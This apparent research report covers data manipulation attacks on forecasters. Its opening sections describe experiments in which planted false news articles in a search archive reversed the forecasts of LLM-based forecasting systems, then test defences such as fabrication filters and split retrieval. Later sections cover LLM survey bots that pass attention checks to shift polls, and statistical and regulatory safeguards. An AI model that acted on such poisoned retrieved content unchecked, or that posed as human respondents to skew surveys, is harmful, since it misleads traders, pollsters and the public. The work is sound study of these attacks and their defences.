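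The researchers built three forecasters from small models that anyone can download. They counted a forecast as flipped if it crossed 0.5 toward the answer the attacker wanted, and left out forecasts that were already on that side. When the attacker wanted "yes", one false article flipped 56 percent of the simplest forecaster's eligible forecasts, five flipped 74 percent, and ten flipped 89 percent.

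Some of those forecasts would have flipped anyway. Language models' answers vary slightly between runs, and 12 percent of forecasts changed sides when the researchers ran the same forecaster twice on the same news. Extra articles on the subject can also raise a forecast, even if they are balanced. When Lu and Zhang added five invented articles per question that gave equal weight to both sides, 30 percent of eligible forecasts flipped to "yes", so the slant of the five false articles accounts for about 44 of the 74 percentage points. The researchers did not run this control with a single article, so it is unclear how much of the 56 percent came from the slant.

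The next table shows what five added articles did to the Brier score of another of the forecasters, one with a stricter relevance filter.

| Articles added per question | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.184 |
| Five neutral | 0.227 |
| Five false, against the forecaster's original answer | 0.372 |
| Five false, always for "yes" | 0.432 |
| Five false, always for "no" | 0.177 |

False articles supporting "no" slightly improved the forecasters' score, because the true answer was "no" for 85 percent of the questions. The forecasters had been giving "yes" too high a probability, and the attack corrected some of that error.

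Even without an attack, these forecasters did worse than a constant guess. Answering 0.15 to every question would have scored about 0.127, and market prices scored 0.074. Few people would stake money on such forecasters, so the experiment is better evidence of how these systems respond to false news than of how much anyone could earn from it.

### Why a stricter filter made things worse

The simplest forecaster kept up to ten articles with a relevance rating of at least 4 out of 6. The stricter one kept up to five with a rating of at least 5. Its instructions also told it to doubt reports from a single source and to consider how rarely such events happen. The stricter forecaster was more accurate on real news, but five false articles supporting "yes" moved its forecasts by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simplest forecaster, after subtracting the effect of the neutral articles.

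Lu and Zhang attribute this to the share of false articles that got through. The false articles were written about the exact subject of the question, so their relevance ratings averaged 5.8, compared with 3.4 for real ones. A stricter relevance filter therefore removed mostly real news. About 3.7 of the five articles that the stricter forecaster could keep were false, compared with 4.1 of ten for the simpler one. An article's relevance is no evidence that it is true. The two forecasters also had different instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the filter's effect.

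The publisher's name made almost no difference to the forecasts, which moved by about 0.21 whether the same articles were labeled as coming from a major news agency or an obscure website.

### Larger models and deployed systems

Small models might simply be easy to fool, so Zhang and Stadie tested five much more capable ones, including Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. They used 183 questions about share prices and 308 about sports, politics and economic figures. They also rebuilt two systems that companies use, the AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok-based system.

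In the first test, the researchers put one false article directly into the material that the model used. A single-retrieval forecaster, which searches once and makes one forecast, then reversed 82 percent of the share forecasts and 74 percent of the other forecasts that had pointed away from the attacker's direction before the attack. On share questions, 17 percent reversed when the researchers reran the forecaster without the article.

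As a control, the researchers put a real article that the forecaster had not yet seen in the same position as the false one. The real article changed 22 percent of decisions about shares, while the false article changed 64 percent. Any new information can change a forecast, but an article written to push a particular forecast is much more likely to do so.

The second test was closer to a real attack because the researchers added the article to the archive and left each system to find it. Fewer forecasts reversed than in the first test.

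| System | Questions | Opposing forecasts reversed when given the article | Runs in which its own search found the article | Opposing forecasts reversed using its own search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single retrieval | Shares | 80% | 17% | 33% |
| Single retrieval | Politics | 88% | 33% | 31% |
| Rebuilt AIA Forecaster | Shares | 54% | 88% | 33% |
| Rebuilt AIA Forecaster | Politics | 63% | 98% | 63% |
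| Rebuilt Grok system | Shares | 93% | 90% | 41% |
| Rebuilt Grok system | Politics | 77% | 97% | 74% |

The single-retrieval forecaster's 33 percent reversal rate on shares is mostly noise. Suppose it makes 100 opposing forecasts and finds the false article for 17 of them. About 76 percent of those 17 reverse, which is 13 forecasts. About 20 percent of the other 83 reverse without the article, which is 17 forecasts. The total is 30, close to the observed 33, and the false article accounts for less than half of these reversals.

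The larger systems found the article far more often because they searched more. If one search has a 17 percent chance of finding it, ten independent searches would find it at least once 84 percent of the time. The rebuilt AIA Forecaster has ten agents that can each search up to six times, although their searches overlap. It also gathers more real news, which weakens the effect of the false article. Each agent saw about 22 passages, compared with five for the single-retrieval forecaster, and changed its decision less often.

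Politics was the most vulnerable subject and sports the least. The two larger systems reversed only 22 and 26 percent of opposing forecasts on sports when they used their own searches.

### Doubts that did not change the forecast

The models had no way to check whether a recent event had happened. When the researchers showed four of them one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated, the models answered yes for 98 percent of the false articles but also for 46 percent of the real ones. When explaining their forecasts, they seldom questioned whether an event was real. Single-retrieval forecasters cited the invented event as a reason in 95 percent of cases and expressed doubt about it in 6 percent.

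The AIA Forecaster's supervisor flagged the problem more often. In 29 percent of attacked runs, it noted that only one report supported the event or that other coverage didn't mention it. But the system uses the supervisor's forecast only when its confidence is high, and otherwise averages the agents' forecasts. The supervisor's forecast replaced the average in only 10 of 300 runs, so its warnings rarely affected the result.

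Contradictory evidence did not make the models more cautious either. Zhang and Stadie gave single-retrieval forecasters two false articles that supported opposite conclusions about the same stock. The articles reduced the proportion of forecasts that were too small for a trader to act on from 68 percent to 31 percent. In one example, a model that had forecast a 0.6 percent rise in Texas Instruments shares forecast a 4 percent rise when the good news came first and a 6.5 percent fall when the bad news came first. A saboteur could use this method to make forecasts unreliable, but a trader could not count on it to move them in a particular direction.

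### Why average accuracy hides the harm

In the share experiment, the attacks did not make forecasts worse on average, so a company might not notice such an attack by monitoring its forecasts' accuracy. The researchers chose the attacker's direction for each share without knowing what the price would do, then compared the forecasts with what happened.

| Attacker's direction | Questions | Correct without the article | Correct with the article |
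|---|---|---|---|
| Turned out right | 96 | 46% | 86% |
| Turned out wrong | 87 | 50% | 15% |
| All questions | 183 | 48% | 52% |

The attacker was right about half the time, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The forecaster had in effect started repeating the attacker's guesses, but a company that checked only the bottom row would have found nothing wrong.

Real attackers would choose the direction that helps their trades, not a random one. A trader who expects a share to fall and wants to sell it first would publish good news to push the forecast up. If the trader's expectations are usually correct, such attacks should make the forecaster less accurate and so be easier to notice. But a trader may need only one attack, and one bad forecast among hundreds hardly changes the forecaster's average accuracy.

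The table also shows that even before the attack, the share price forecasts were no better than a coin toss, so a careful trader would not have relied on them. The results on politics matter more in practice because language models have shown skill on political questions.

### What the experiments leave out

Zhang and Stadie built copies of the two deployed systems from published descriptions and attacked the copies. These searched fixed archives of about 3,000 to 4,500 passages, while the real systems search the live web, and the AIA Forecaster also uses Bridgewater's own collection of high-quality news. The real systems may retrieve a false article less often because they search far more material. But Lu and Zhang's forecasters retrieved 84 percent of the false articles from among millions of real ones, which suggests that a larger archive does not solve the problem. In both studies, the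 researchers put the false articles into the archive themselves, whereas an attacker would first have to get a search service to collect them.

A fixed archive also contains no corrections. When a false article reported that the US Federal Trade Commission had fined Disney $2.5 billion, the rebuilt Grok system changed its five-day forecast for Disney shares from a 1.4 percent rise to a 2.4 percent fall. In reality, reporters would call the regulator and Disney would deny the story, perhaps within the hour. Lu and Zhang used an article saying that the cryptocurrency company Tether was bankrupt, which Tether would deny just as quickly. A forecaster that searched again would then find the denial next to the original claim.

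The experiments therefore apply best to the time between publication and denial. That may be long enough to mislead an automated trading program, as the Litecoin case suggests, but a false article is less useful against someone who forecasts once a month. The effect was also weaker for longer forecasts. In another test, on 37 shares, the article reversed 72 percent of opposing forecasts for the next seven days and 54 percent for the next 30.

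A less dramatic falsehood might go unchallenged for longer, but it has less effect. Zhang and Stadie's subtler false articles reversed 32 percent of opposing forecasts, compared with 74 percent for the more dramatic ones. Neither study simulated trades, so neither shows whether an attacker would have made money.

### Filtering and splitting the news

Zhang and Stadie tested two defences. The first is a filter, a model that removes passages it classifies as fabricated before the forecast is made. The second is split retrieval, in which the forecaster divides its archive into eight parts, makes one forecast from each, and reports the median (for eight forecasts, the average of the middle two when ranked). A single false article is in only one part, so it can affect only one forecast. Suppose seven forecasts are for a 1 percent rise and the eighth, distorted by the article, is for a 7 percent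 fall. The average is zero, but the median is still a 1 percent rise.

Both defences worked well against a single false article about a share.

| Defence | Opposing forecasts reversed, without and with the defence | Decisions the defence changed when there was no attack | Decisions that changed on an ordinary rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 74% and 23% | 27% | 18% |
| Split retrieval | 82% and 14% | 21% | 9% |

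The figures for split retrieval overstate its benefit, because the undefended forecaster had the article in all eight of its runs. In a test where the forecasters had to find the article themselves, split retrieval reduced reversals only from 22 to 14 percent.

The last two columns show the defenses' side effects on clean news. Some decisions change whenever a language model repeats a forecast. Beyond that baseline, the filter raised the share of changed decisions by about 9 percentage points, and split retrieval raised it by about 12. Forecasters search mainly to find fresh news, but the filter discards much of it because the models can't tell new facts from invented ones. It removed almost every false article, but also 34 percent of the real passages and 47 percent of the fresh real articles that the researchers added as a test.

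Using both defences together gave more protection but had greater drawbacks. The combined system discarded 39 percent of the real passages it retrieved and needed 48 language model calls per forecast, compared with one for a single-retrieval forecaster. It changed 29 percent of decisions on clean news, and more of its forecasts were too small to act on. Zhang and Stadie found no clear loss of accuracy from either defence on clean news, but their test could not have detected a loss of a few percentage points.

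An attacker who knew about either defence could adapt to it. Combining the two worked against small attacks but became less effective as the attacker put in more effort. Split retrieval also requires control of the archive, so a company that searches the open web can use only the filter.

Lu and Zhang tried three other defences on their small models, with similar results. A list of approved publishers stopped articles from unknown websites without reducing accuracy, but it works only if the system can confirm where an article came from. Making a separate forecast from each article and taking the median protected against a single false article and improved the Brier score on real news from 0.250 to 0.222, but it gave much less protection once false articles made up most of the material. A detector of machine-written text removed all the original false articles but missed most after the researchers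 changed how the model wrote.

### Election forecasts built on polls

Election forecasters usually average many polls and estimate each candidate's chance of winning from the size of the lead. An attacker can add false data by lying to a pollster, who counts the answer as another voter's, without having to alter the pollster's files.

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025, PNAS) describes a program that uses a language model to answer online surveys. The program gives itself an age, income, home state and other details, remembers its earlier answers and imitates human typing. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials of questions that researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents. When Westwood told it to favour the Republicans, it chose the Republican candidate for president in 97 percent of trials, but the party membership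 it reported hardly changed.

Westwood then examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which had an average of 1,599 respondents. He calculated that 10 to 52 false responses, depending on the poll, would have changed which candidate was ahead, and that 55 to 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error. He did not insert false responses into any real poll.

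The numbers are small because the race was close. Suppose 784 of 1,600 people choose one candidate and 768 choose the other, a lead of one percentage point. Adding 17 false answers for the second candidate, about 1 percent of the new total, puts that candidate ahead by one answer. Pollsters give some answers more weight than others, so the number needed would depend on who the false respondents claimed to be.

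Changing the leader in a close poll matters little to a forecaster who uses the size of the lead, because a one-point lead and a tie are nearly the same result. The attack has to reach several polls to matter much. Westwood also simulated this case, with an attacker who adds fewer than 30 false answers to each of five polls of 1,500 people. The forecaster averages these with five unaltered polls. The false answers were enough to make a narrow lead look like a statistical tie.

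Averaging polls gives limited protection against false answers. Thirty false answers move the lead in one such poll by about 2 points, and so move the average of all ten by about 1 point. Chance alone typically shifts the lead in a poll of that size by about 2.6 points, so nobody would notice the change in a single poll. Averaging ten polls cuts the typical chance error to about 0.8 points, which is less than the 1-point shift from the false answers.

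### How many survey answers are false

Getting into the polls is the harder part, because an attacker must create accounts with a survey company and then receive invitations to the right surveys. Westwood thinks that polls anyone can join are the most vulnerable, and that polls which choose people by random phone number or home address are probably immune. *Public opinion trends in American society* also describes opt-in surveys as more at risk.

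Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, ran a survey with hidden tests for AI on seven platforms. Between 6 and 41 percent of respondents failed at least one test, compared with 2.4 percent of people who took the survey in person. Some who failed may have been people who looked up or pasted their answers. The tests caught every AI program whose designer did not know about the tests, unless a person helped the program.

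One designer who had full knowledge of the tests built a program that the tests never detected. It cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1, so the researchers think such programs are unlikely to be common. That reasoning applies to people who want the payment, but someone who wants to move a poll could generate 52 responses for about $324.

The people behind most AI respondents today seem to be participants trying to earn a few dollars, as Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) describe them in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*. The AI answers can distort a poll, but they are not a data manipulation attack because nobody intends to move a forecast.

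Rothschild, Barari and other survey researchers (2026) argue that Westwood's paper and two later ones exaggerate the threat and confuse several separate risks. PNAS rejected their reply. One of the reply's authors works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it, so they may have an interest in the question, although Prolific had the lowest failure rate of the seven platforms.

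If someone did corrupt a poll, the result could also mislead a forecaster that reads news. The articles about the poll would be real and report its figures correctly, so filtering out fabricated articles would not remove them.

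## How forecasters and market operators can protect the data

A data manipulation attack fails if someone finds the false data before the attacker profits, or if the forecaster's method barely responds to a few false values. Forecasters can check their data, use methods that limit the effect of false values and set alarms for unusual figures. Market operators can also change how they calculate settlement values and which contracts they offer.

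### Checking one past value

Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2017), in *Explicit Defense Actions Against Test-Set Attacks*, worked out which past value a forecaster should verify when there is time to verify only one. They treated the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the forecaster moves first and the attacker sees that move before responding. The forecaster publishes the model and announces which day's value will be checked. The attacker then alters the other values, within a budget. The forecaster does not know the attacker's goal, but wants to keep the forecasts as close as possible to those from honest data.

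Attackers can have infinitely many different targets, but to find the worst case, the forecaster needs to consider only a saboteur who pushes the forecast as far as the budget allows. No attacker with the same budget can move the forecast further, and one who was aiming for the saboteur's forecast and did not mind the effort would move it just as far.

In a linear model, the most the saboteur can shift the forecasts is the budget times the largest singular value of the matrix A, which lists how far each input moves each forecast. Checking a day's data removes that day's column from A. To choose which day to check, the forecaster can delete each column on its own, calculate the largest singular value of the remaining matrix, and pick the day whose deletion gives the smallest value.

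Alfeld and colleagues illustrate this with a model that forecasts a share price for Friday and Saturday from the prices on Wednesday and Thursday:

Friday = 1.5 × Thursday − 1.0 × Wednesday

Saturday = 1.5 × Friday − 1.0 × Thursday = 1.25 × Thursday − 1.5 × Wednesday

The matrix A is [ −1, 1.5 ; −1.5, 1.25 ], with Wednesday's column first. Suppose the squares of the attacker's changes sum to at most 1.

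| Value checked | Worst attack | Shift in Friday's forecast | Shift in Saturday's forecast | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wednesday −0.68, Thursday +0.74 | +1.78 | +1.94 | 6.92 |
| Wednesday | Thursday +1 | +1.50 | +1.25 | 3.81 |
| Thursday | Wednesday +1 | −1.00 | −1.50 | 3.25 |

Checking Thursday's data is best and cuts the worst-case squared error by 53 percent. Checking Wednesday's is almost as good, because the strongest attack changes the two days' data in opposite directions, which either check prevents.

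The forecaster could do better by keeping the choice secret. Suppose the forecaster checks Thursday with 54 percent probability and Wednesday otherwise, and the attacker must act without knowing which. The average squared error is then at most 1.75, however the attacker divides the budget, compared with 3.25 for an announced check. Alfeld and colleagues leave out random choices to keep their analysis simple. They also assume that the forecaster only corrects the checked value, but a forecaster who found one false price would probably distrust the others too.

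### Which value to check

Alfeld and colleagues tested the method on futures for gold, silver, platinum, palladium, natural gas, rough rice, the Russian rouble, eurodollar deposits and two share indexes. For each, they fitted a model of order 5 to about a month of daily settlement prices and forecast seven days ahead. In all ten markets, the best value to check was the latest price. Checking it reduced the worst-case squared error by amounts ranging from 78 percent for the rouble to more than 97 percent for silver.

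A 78 percent cut in squared error reduces the size of the error by 53 percent, and a 97 percent cut reduces it by 83 percent. The benefit is still large, and the check is very easy because the exchange publishes its settlement prices and anyone can compare a data supplier's copy with them. The check would not help against a trader who moved the real settlement price by buying or selling, because the supplier's copy would match the published price.

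The latest price also had the largest weight in all ten models, so the results don't show whether a forecaster should check the latest value or the one with the largest weight. To find out, the researchers generated 10,000 random weakly stationary models of order 5. Checking the latest value was best in 49 percent of them, and checking the value with the largest weight was best in 55 percent. In 24 percent, the best value to check was neither of these. When the latest value also had the largest weight, it was nearly always the best one to check.

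The best value to check can also depend on how far ahead the forecasts go. In the one-week model used earlier, which forecasts from Monday's and Tuesday's values with weights of −0.6 and 0.5, a forecaster who needs only Wednesday's forecast should check Monday's value. If the forecasts for Thursday and Friday matter just as much, Tuesday's value is the better choice, because an error in it distorts Friday's forecast more. A computer can do the full calculation in a fraction of a second, so there is little reason to rely on a rule of thumb.

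The method requires a linear model, a known limit on the attacker and a perfect check. The forecaster can choose what to check without knowing the attacker's total budget, because doubling the budget quadruples the squared error whichever values are checked. But the forecaster needs to know which values are easier to alter. If last week's storage figure is easy to falsify and yesterday's price is almost impossible to change, it may be better to check the storage figure even if it has a smaller weight.

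A forecaster can use the same calculation to choose between models. Suppose one model forecasts the latest price for each of the next seven days, and another forecasts the average of the latest five prices. With a budget of 1, the worst-case squared error is 7 for the first model and 1.4 for the second. But the second model reacts more slowly to real price changes, so it may forecast worse whenever there is no attack.

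### Limiting the effect of extreme values

Robust estimation is a family of statistical methods that limit how much a few extreme values can change the result. The median is the simplest example. Suppose the last five gas prices were $3.02, $3.00, $3.05, $3.03 and $3.04, and an attacker changes the $3.00 to $3.50. The average rises by 10 cents, but the median rises by only 1 cent, from $3.03 to $3.04. Changing the $3.00 to $30 instead would have no further effect on the median. The attacker would have to alter three of the five prices to move the median as far as they liked. Taking the median of several separate forecasts, as in the defence against false news, works for the same reason.

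The median reacts as slowly to real news as it does to manipulated prices. If the price jumps by 50 cents and stays there, the median of the latest five prices remains near the old level until the third day at the new one. The median is also less precise than the average even when no one has tampered with the data. If errors follow a normal bell curve, a forecaster needs about 57 percent more observations to estimate a typical value as precisely with the median as with the average.

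Other methods compromise between the two. For example, training can penalize small errors by their square and large ones only in proportion to their size, so that a single extreme value has less influence on the weights. Support vector regression also avoids squaring large errors. In the 2018 tests by Luo, Hong and Fang on altered electricity records, it was one of the two methods that held up best. The other was ordinary linear regression, which does square large errors, so the results are weak evidence for robust methods.

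Robust methods offer much less protection when none of the false values is extreme. In the earlier lending example, the company raised its least-squares profit trend from −0.5 to +0.1 by moving real sales between quarters. A common robust method takes the median of the slopes between every pair of quarters. It gives −0.5 for the honest figures and 0 for the altered ones, so the lender would still miss the decline. The company altered four of the five figures, and each new figure was ordinary for that company.

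### Training on altered data

A forecaster can also prepare a neural network for attacks by including altered data in its training, a method called adversarial training. Anand and Pappas first trained their forecasting model on clean data. They then calculated attacks against it and trained it further to predict the true future values from the altered inputs. The table shows the model's average error on three of their datasets before and after this extra training.

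| Data | Normal error, before and after | Error under attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121 and 0.0127 | 0.0692 and 0.0655 |
| River flow | 10.6 and 7.4 | 12.1 and 10.1 |
| US births | 379 and 366 | 380 and 367 |

After the extra training, the error under attack was lower on all three datasets, but on two of them this was mainly because the forecaster had become more accurate in general. On river flow, the attack added 1.4 to the error before the training and 2.8 after it. On traffic, the attack did slightly less damage after the training, but accuracy on clean data also fell slightly.

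Anand and Pappas also report that, on electricity data, training against attacks limited by an alarm instead of by size reduced the error per unit of change to the data by about 10 percent. But the attackers limited by the alarm made larger changes, so the total error was higher, at 225 compared with 154.

Adversarial training worked much better in the wind power study described earlier, where it made the forecaster for Germany far more robust, so the benefit seems to vary greatly between forecasters. It also takes more computing than ordinary training, because a program has to calculate new attacks as the model learns. A model trained against one kind of attack may still be vulnerable to another.

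### Guarantees for bounded changes

A test can show only that particular attacks failed, while a guarantee covers every attack within a stated budget, including attacks that nobody has thought of. For a linear model, the largest singular value already provides such a guarantee, as with the limit of 0.92 in the one-week model.

A trader can use such a limit when deciding whether to accept a price. Suppose the trader forecasts $3.10 and knows that an attack within the budget could have raised the forecast by at most 3 cents. The forecast from unaltered data would then be at least $3.07, so buying at $3.05 still looks profitable, but buying at $3.08 might not be.

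Guarantees are harder to get for neural networks. One method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to the inputs many times and averages the resulting forecasts. Suppose the forecaster adds noise of about 20 cents to every past price and forces every forecast to lie between $2.50 and $3.50. If the attacker's changes have a total size of 5 cents, the noisy honest prices and the noisy altered prices overlap by about 90 percent. The forecasts can differ only in the remaining 10 percent of cases, and by no more than $1 each time, so the attack can shift the average forecast by at most about 10 cents.

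That guarantee is not very useful, because the same attack would shift a forecast that simply repeats the latest price by only 5 cents. Doubling the noise would halve the limit, but 40 cents of noise would hide most of the real daily movement in gas prices. All these guarantees also hold only if the attacker's changes stay within the budget the forecaster assumed.

### Alarms and slow changes

An anomaly detector raises an alarm when new data look unusual. Anand and Pappas tested two detectors on one customer's hourly electricity use. One compares each new reading with the average of the model's earlier forecasts for that hour. The other is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses recent data into two numbers and then rebuilds the data from them. It tends to rebuild unusual data badly, so a large error triggers the alarm.

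| Alarm | False alarms | Size of the undetected attack | Average forecast error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with earlier forecasts | 2 to 3 a year | 236 | 108 |
| Autoencoder | 4 to 5 a month | 634 | 225 |

The normal error was about 46 in both cases. Anand and Pappas prefer the autoencoder because attackers caused less error per unit of change. But most forecasters would care more about the total error, which was twice as high with the autoencoder. They would also have to investigate many more false alarms with it. The researchers trained a separate version of the forecaster for each alarm, so the difference may not be entirely due to the alarms.

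Lowering an alarm's threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. Suppose the forecast errors for honest gas prices follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 cents. An alarm set at 12 cents will produce about 11 false alarms in a year of 250 trading days. If an attacker adds 5 cents to a price, the alarm has only about a 12 percent chance of catching it. Raising the threshold to 18 cents cuts false alarms to fewer than one a year, but the chance of catching the attack falls to about 1.5 percent. Real prices make large jumps more often than a bell curve implies, so false alarms would probably be more frequent.

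Gradual changes are even harder to detect. Suppose an attacker who controls a price feed adds 1 cent to the true price on the first day, 2 cents on the second and so on. By day 15, the price is 15 cents too high, but a forecaster who compares each price with the previous day's sees only 1 extra cent a day, because that price was false too.

Adding up the differences over many days can reveal some slow attacks, but not this one. Over 15 days, genuine price changes of about 6 cents a day typically add up to a net move of 23 cents, up or down, so an extra 15 cents would not stand out. Zhang and colleagues expect attackers to prefer gradual drifts, which are hard to detect but can do considerable damage as they build up.

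Some attacks can grow quickly without setting off an alarm. Suppose an alarm monitors only a signal inside the model, equal to today's value minus 1.39 times yesterday's. An attacker who makes each day's change to the data 1.39 times the previous day's does not affect this signal after the first day. A change of 1 cent grows to 27 cents in ten days, and the forecast goes wrong once the attacker stops. Anand and Pappas found a weakness with this growth rate in a simple forecaster they had trained. An alarm that also monitored the data itself could detect the growth.

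### Independent second sources

The slow attack on the price feed is easy to find with a second copy of the same prices. Two suppliers should report the same settlement price for a given day, so a difference of 1 cent would be visible on the first day of the attack. Real price movements don't hide the change, because they appear in both copies. Comparing sources can therefore reveal changes that no alarm could find in one source.

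If two sources disagree, the forecaster knows that one is wrong but not which. With three, the forecaster can use the median, and an attacker has to alter at least two sources to move the median outside the range of the honest figures. The extra data costs money, and the forecaster may have to wait if one source publishes later than the others. For measurements such as temperature, the forecaster also has to allow for honest differences between instruments, so an attacker may be able to make small changes without being noticed.

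A second source is useful only if it obtains its figures separately. Two data companies may resell the same feed, and two news sites may repeat the same report. In 2004, Gas Daily questioned a mistaken storage figure with Dominion, the company that had reported it, and an employee wrongly confirmed it. Privately reported data may have no second source at all. If one company is the only seller of gas at a remote hub, only its customers can contradict the price it reports.

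The forecaster also has to make the comparison before acting on the forecast. Weather enthusiasts noticed the false temperature at the Paris airport the same evening, but too late to stop the bets paying out. A program can compare two price feeds in a fraction of a second, but checking a storage report against a company's own records may take weeks.

### Settlement values that are harder to move

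A market operator can make manipulation more expensive by averaging prices over a longer period. In the earlier gas example, an attacker overpaid by $100,000 on 100 contracts to raise a two-minute average by 2 cents. If the period were 30 minutes, honest traders would trade 15 times as many contracts at the same rate of trading. The attacker would need to buy 1,500 contracts at the same inflated price to raise the average by 2 cents, overpaying by $1.5 million.

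This protects forecasters as well as traders, since they use settlement values as data. The best evidence that it works comes from Polymarket. After it switched to a 60-second average for its five-minute Bitcoin bets in August 2026, the suspicious bursts of trading were no longer concentrated in close periods. However, a longer average includes older information. If real news raises the price by 20 cents halfway through the averaging period, the average will rise by only about 10 cents.

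Market operators can also choose a statistic that makes measurements harder to manipulate. If the Paris bets had depended on the highest hourly average instead of the highest single reading, twelve minutes at 5°C too warm would have raised the average for one evening hour by only 1°C. That hour would still have been cooler than the afternoon, so the day's official high would not have changed. Using the median of three nearby stations would have forced the attacker to tamper with at least two.

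Exchanges can also limit sudden price movements. *CFTC Staff Urges Markets to Strengthen Volatility Controls* describes a staff advisory that recommends price bands, circuit breakers and daily price limits. A price band rejects orders too far from the current price, a circuit breaker pauses trading after a large move, and a daily limit caps the day's move. These controls make it harder to push a price far in a few seconds, but they may not stop a manipulator who needs to move it by only 2 cents. They can also keep the price from reaching its correct level after real news, which leaves a forecaster who uses that day's settlement value with an outdated figure.

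### Auditing reported prices

Averaging prices over a longer period helps little if the reported prices are false. Someone has to check a company's reports against its invoices or other records to protect a price index. A company can also have staff outside the trading department submit the prices, since traders could profit from a false report.

Random audits are much better at catching repeated lies than single ones. Suppose a company reports 100 trades a month and three of them are false. An auditor who checks 20 at random has a 49 percent chance of picking at least one false report. If the company does this every month for a year and the auditor checks 20 trades each month, the chance rises above 99.9 percent. Dominion's gas traders sent false price reports to index publishers for almost two years. Monthly checks would very probably have exposed them, provided the auditor could see the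 real trading records.

An audit usually takes place after contracts have paid out, so it protects the index mainly by deterring false reports. But if audits become too expensive, some companies may stop reporting, which gives any remaining false report more influence on the index.

### Contracts that one person can decide

Exchanges can also refuse to list contracts that are too easy to manipulate. Brattle's *The Challenges of Detecting Event Contract Manipulation* (2026) explains that under the US Commodity Exchange Act, exchanges licensed by the CFTC must not list contracts that are susceptible to manipulation (Core Principle 3) and must be able to detect and investigate violations of their rules (Core Principle 2).

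In March 2026, CFTC staff reminded exchanges of these duties and warned that some types of event contract carry a higher risk of manipulation, according to the trade news site InGame. The legal blog Regulatory Oversight argued that the rules seem to exclude contracts on events such as wars and assassinations, because an exchange cannot stop someone from causing them.

The CFTC (2026) then proposed a rule on event contracts in June. Readers disagreed about whether it dealt with "mention markets", where people bet on whether a particular person will say a certain word. PTG (2026), a group representing trading firms, concluded from the proposal's reasoning that the CFTC should not approve mention markets. Experts cited in *Mention markets could be the gap in CFTC prediction rules* thought the proposal had left out one of the most vulnerable types of contract.

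CFTC staff addressed mention markets directly on September 22, 2026, in an advisory that *CFTC Issues Staff Advisory on "Mention Market" Event Contracts* (2026) identifies as Staff Letter 26-27. It also covers contracts on whether a person will attend an event or interact with someone else. Randall (2026), in *CFTC warns prediction market exchanges on 'mention markets'*, reports that staff will presume such contracts are susceptible to manipulation, so an exchange has to show that it has adequate safeguards. The advisory does not ban the contracts or create new legal duties. Staff will consider four things:

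1. Whether the person has legal or professional obligations that would deter them from manipulating the outcome.
2. Whether somebody else could pressure or trick the person into deciding it.
3. Whether outsiders can verify what the person did, which is difficult for informal or private events.
4. Whether the exchange has designed its monitoring and its limits on traders' positions for the risks of that particular contract.

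The advisory contrasts these contracts with bets on elections, interest rates and total sports scores, which no single person controls. The same reasoning favours using several weather stations over one.

The advisory followed the case of George Santos, a former member of Congress who traded a contract on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address. The CFTC found that he had also posted misleading statements on social media to move the price. Those posts fit the definition of a data manipulation attack because other traders could use them to forecast whether he would attend. Randall reports that Santos settled in July 2026. He had to return $17,569.98 in profits, pay a $17,500 penalty and stay off CFTC-registered exchanges for three years. In purely financial terms, a trader facing the same penalties would gain on average if the chance of being caught were below about 50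 percent.

That chance depends heavily on the exchanges. The CFTC's enforcement division had fewer than 100 people, according to a former director, while US prediction markets listed more than 1,600 event contracts by 2025. Foley's *CFTC Enforcement Brings Another Event Contracts Case* (2026) describes a case in which the exchange noticed the suspicious trading, investigated it and referred it to the CFTC. But an exchange mainly has records of orders and trades, and may have none of who spoke to a candidate's staff or stood beside a thermometer.
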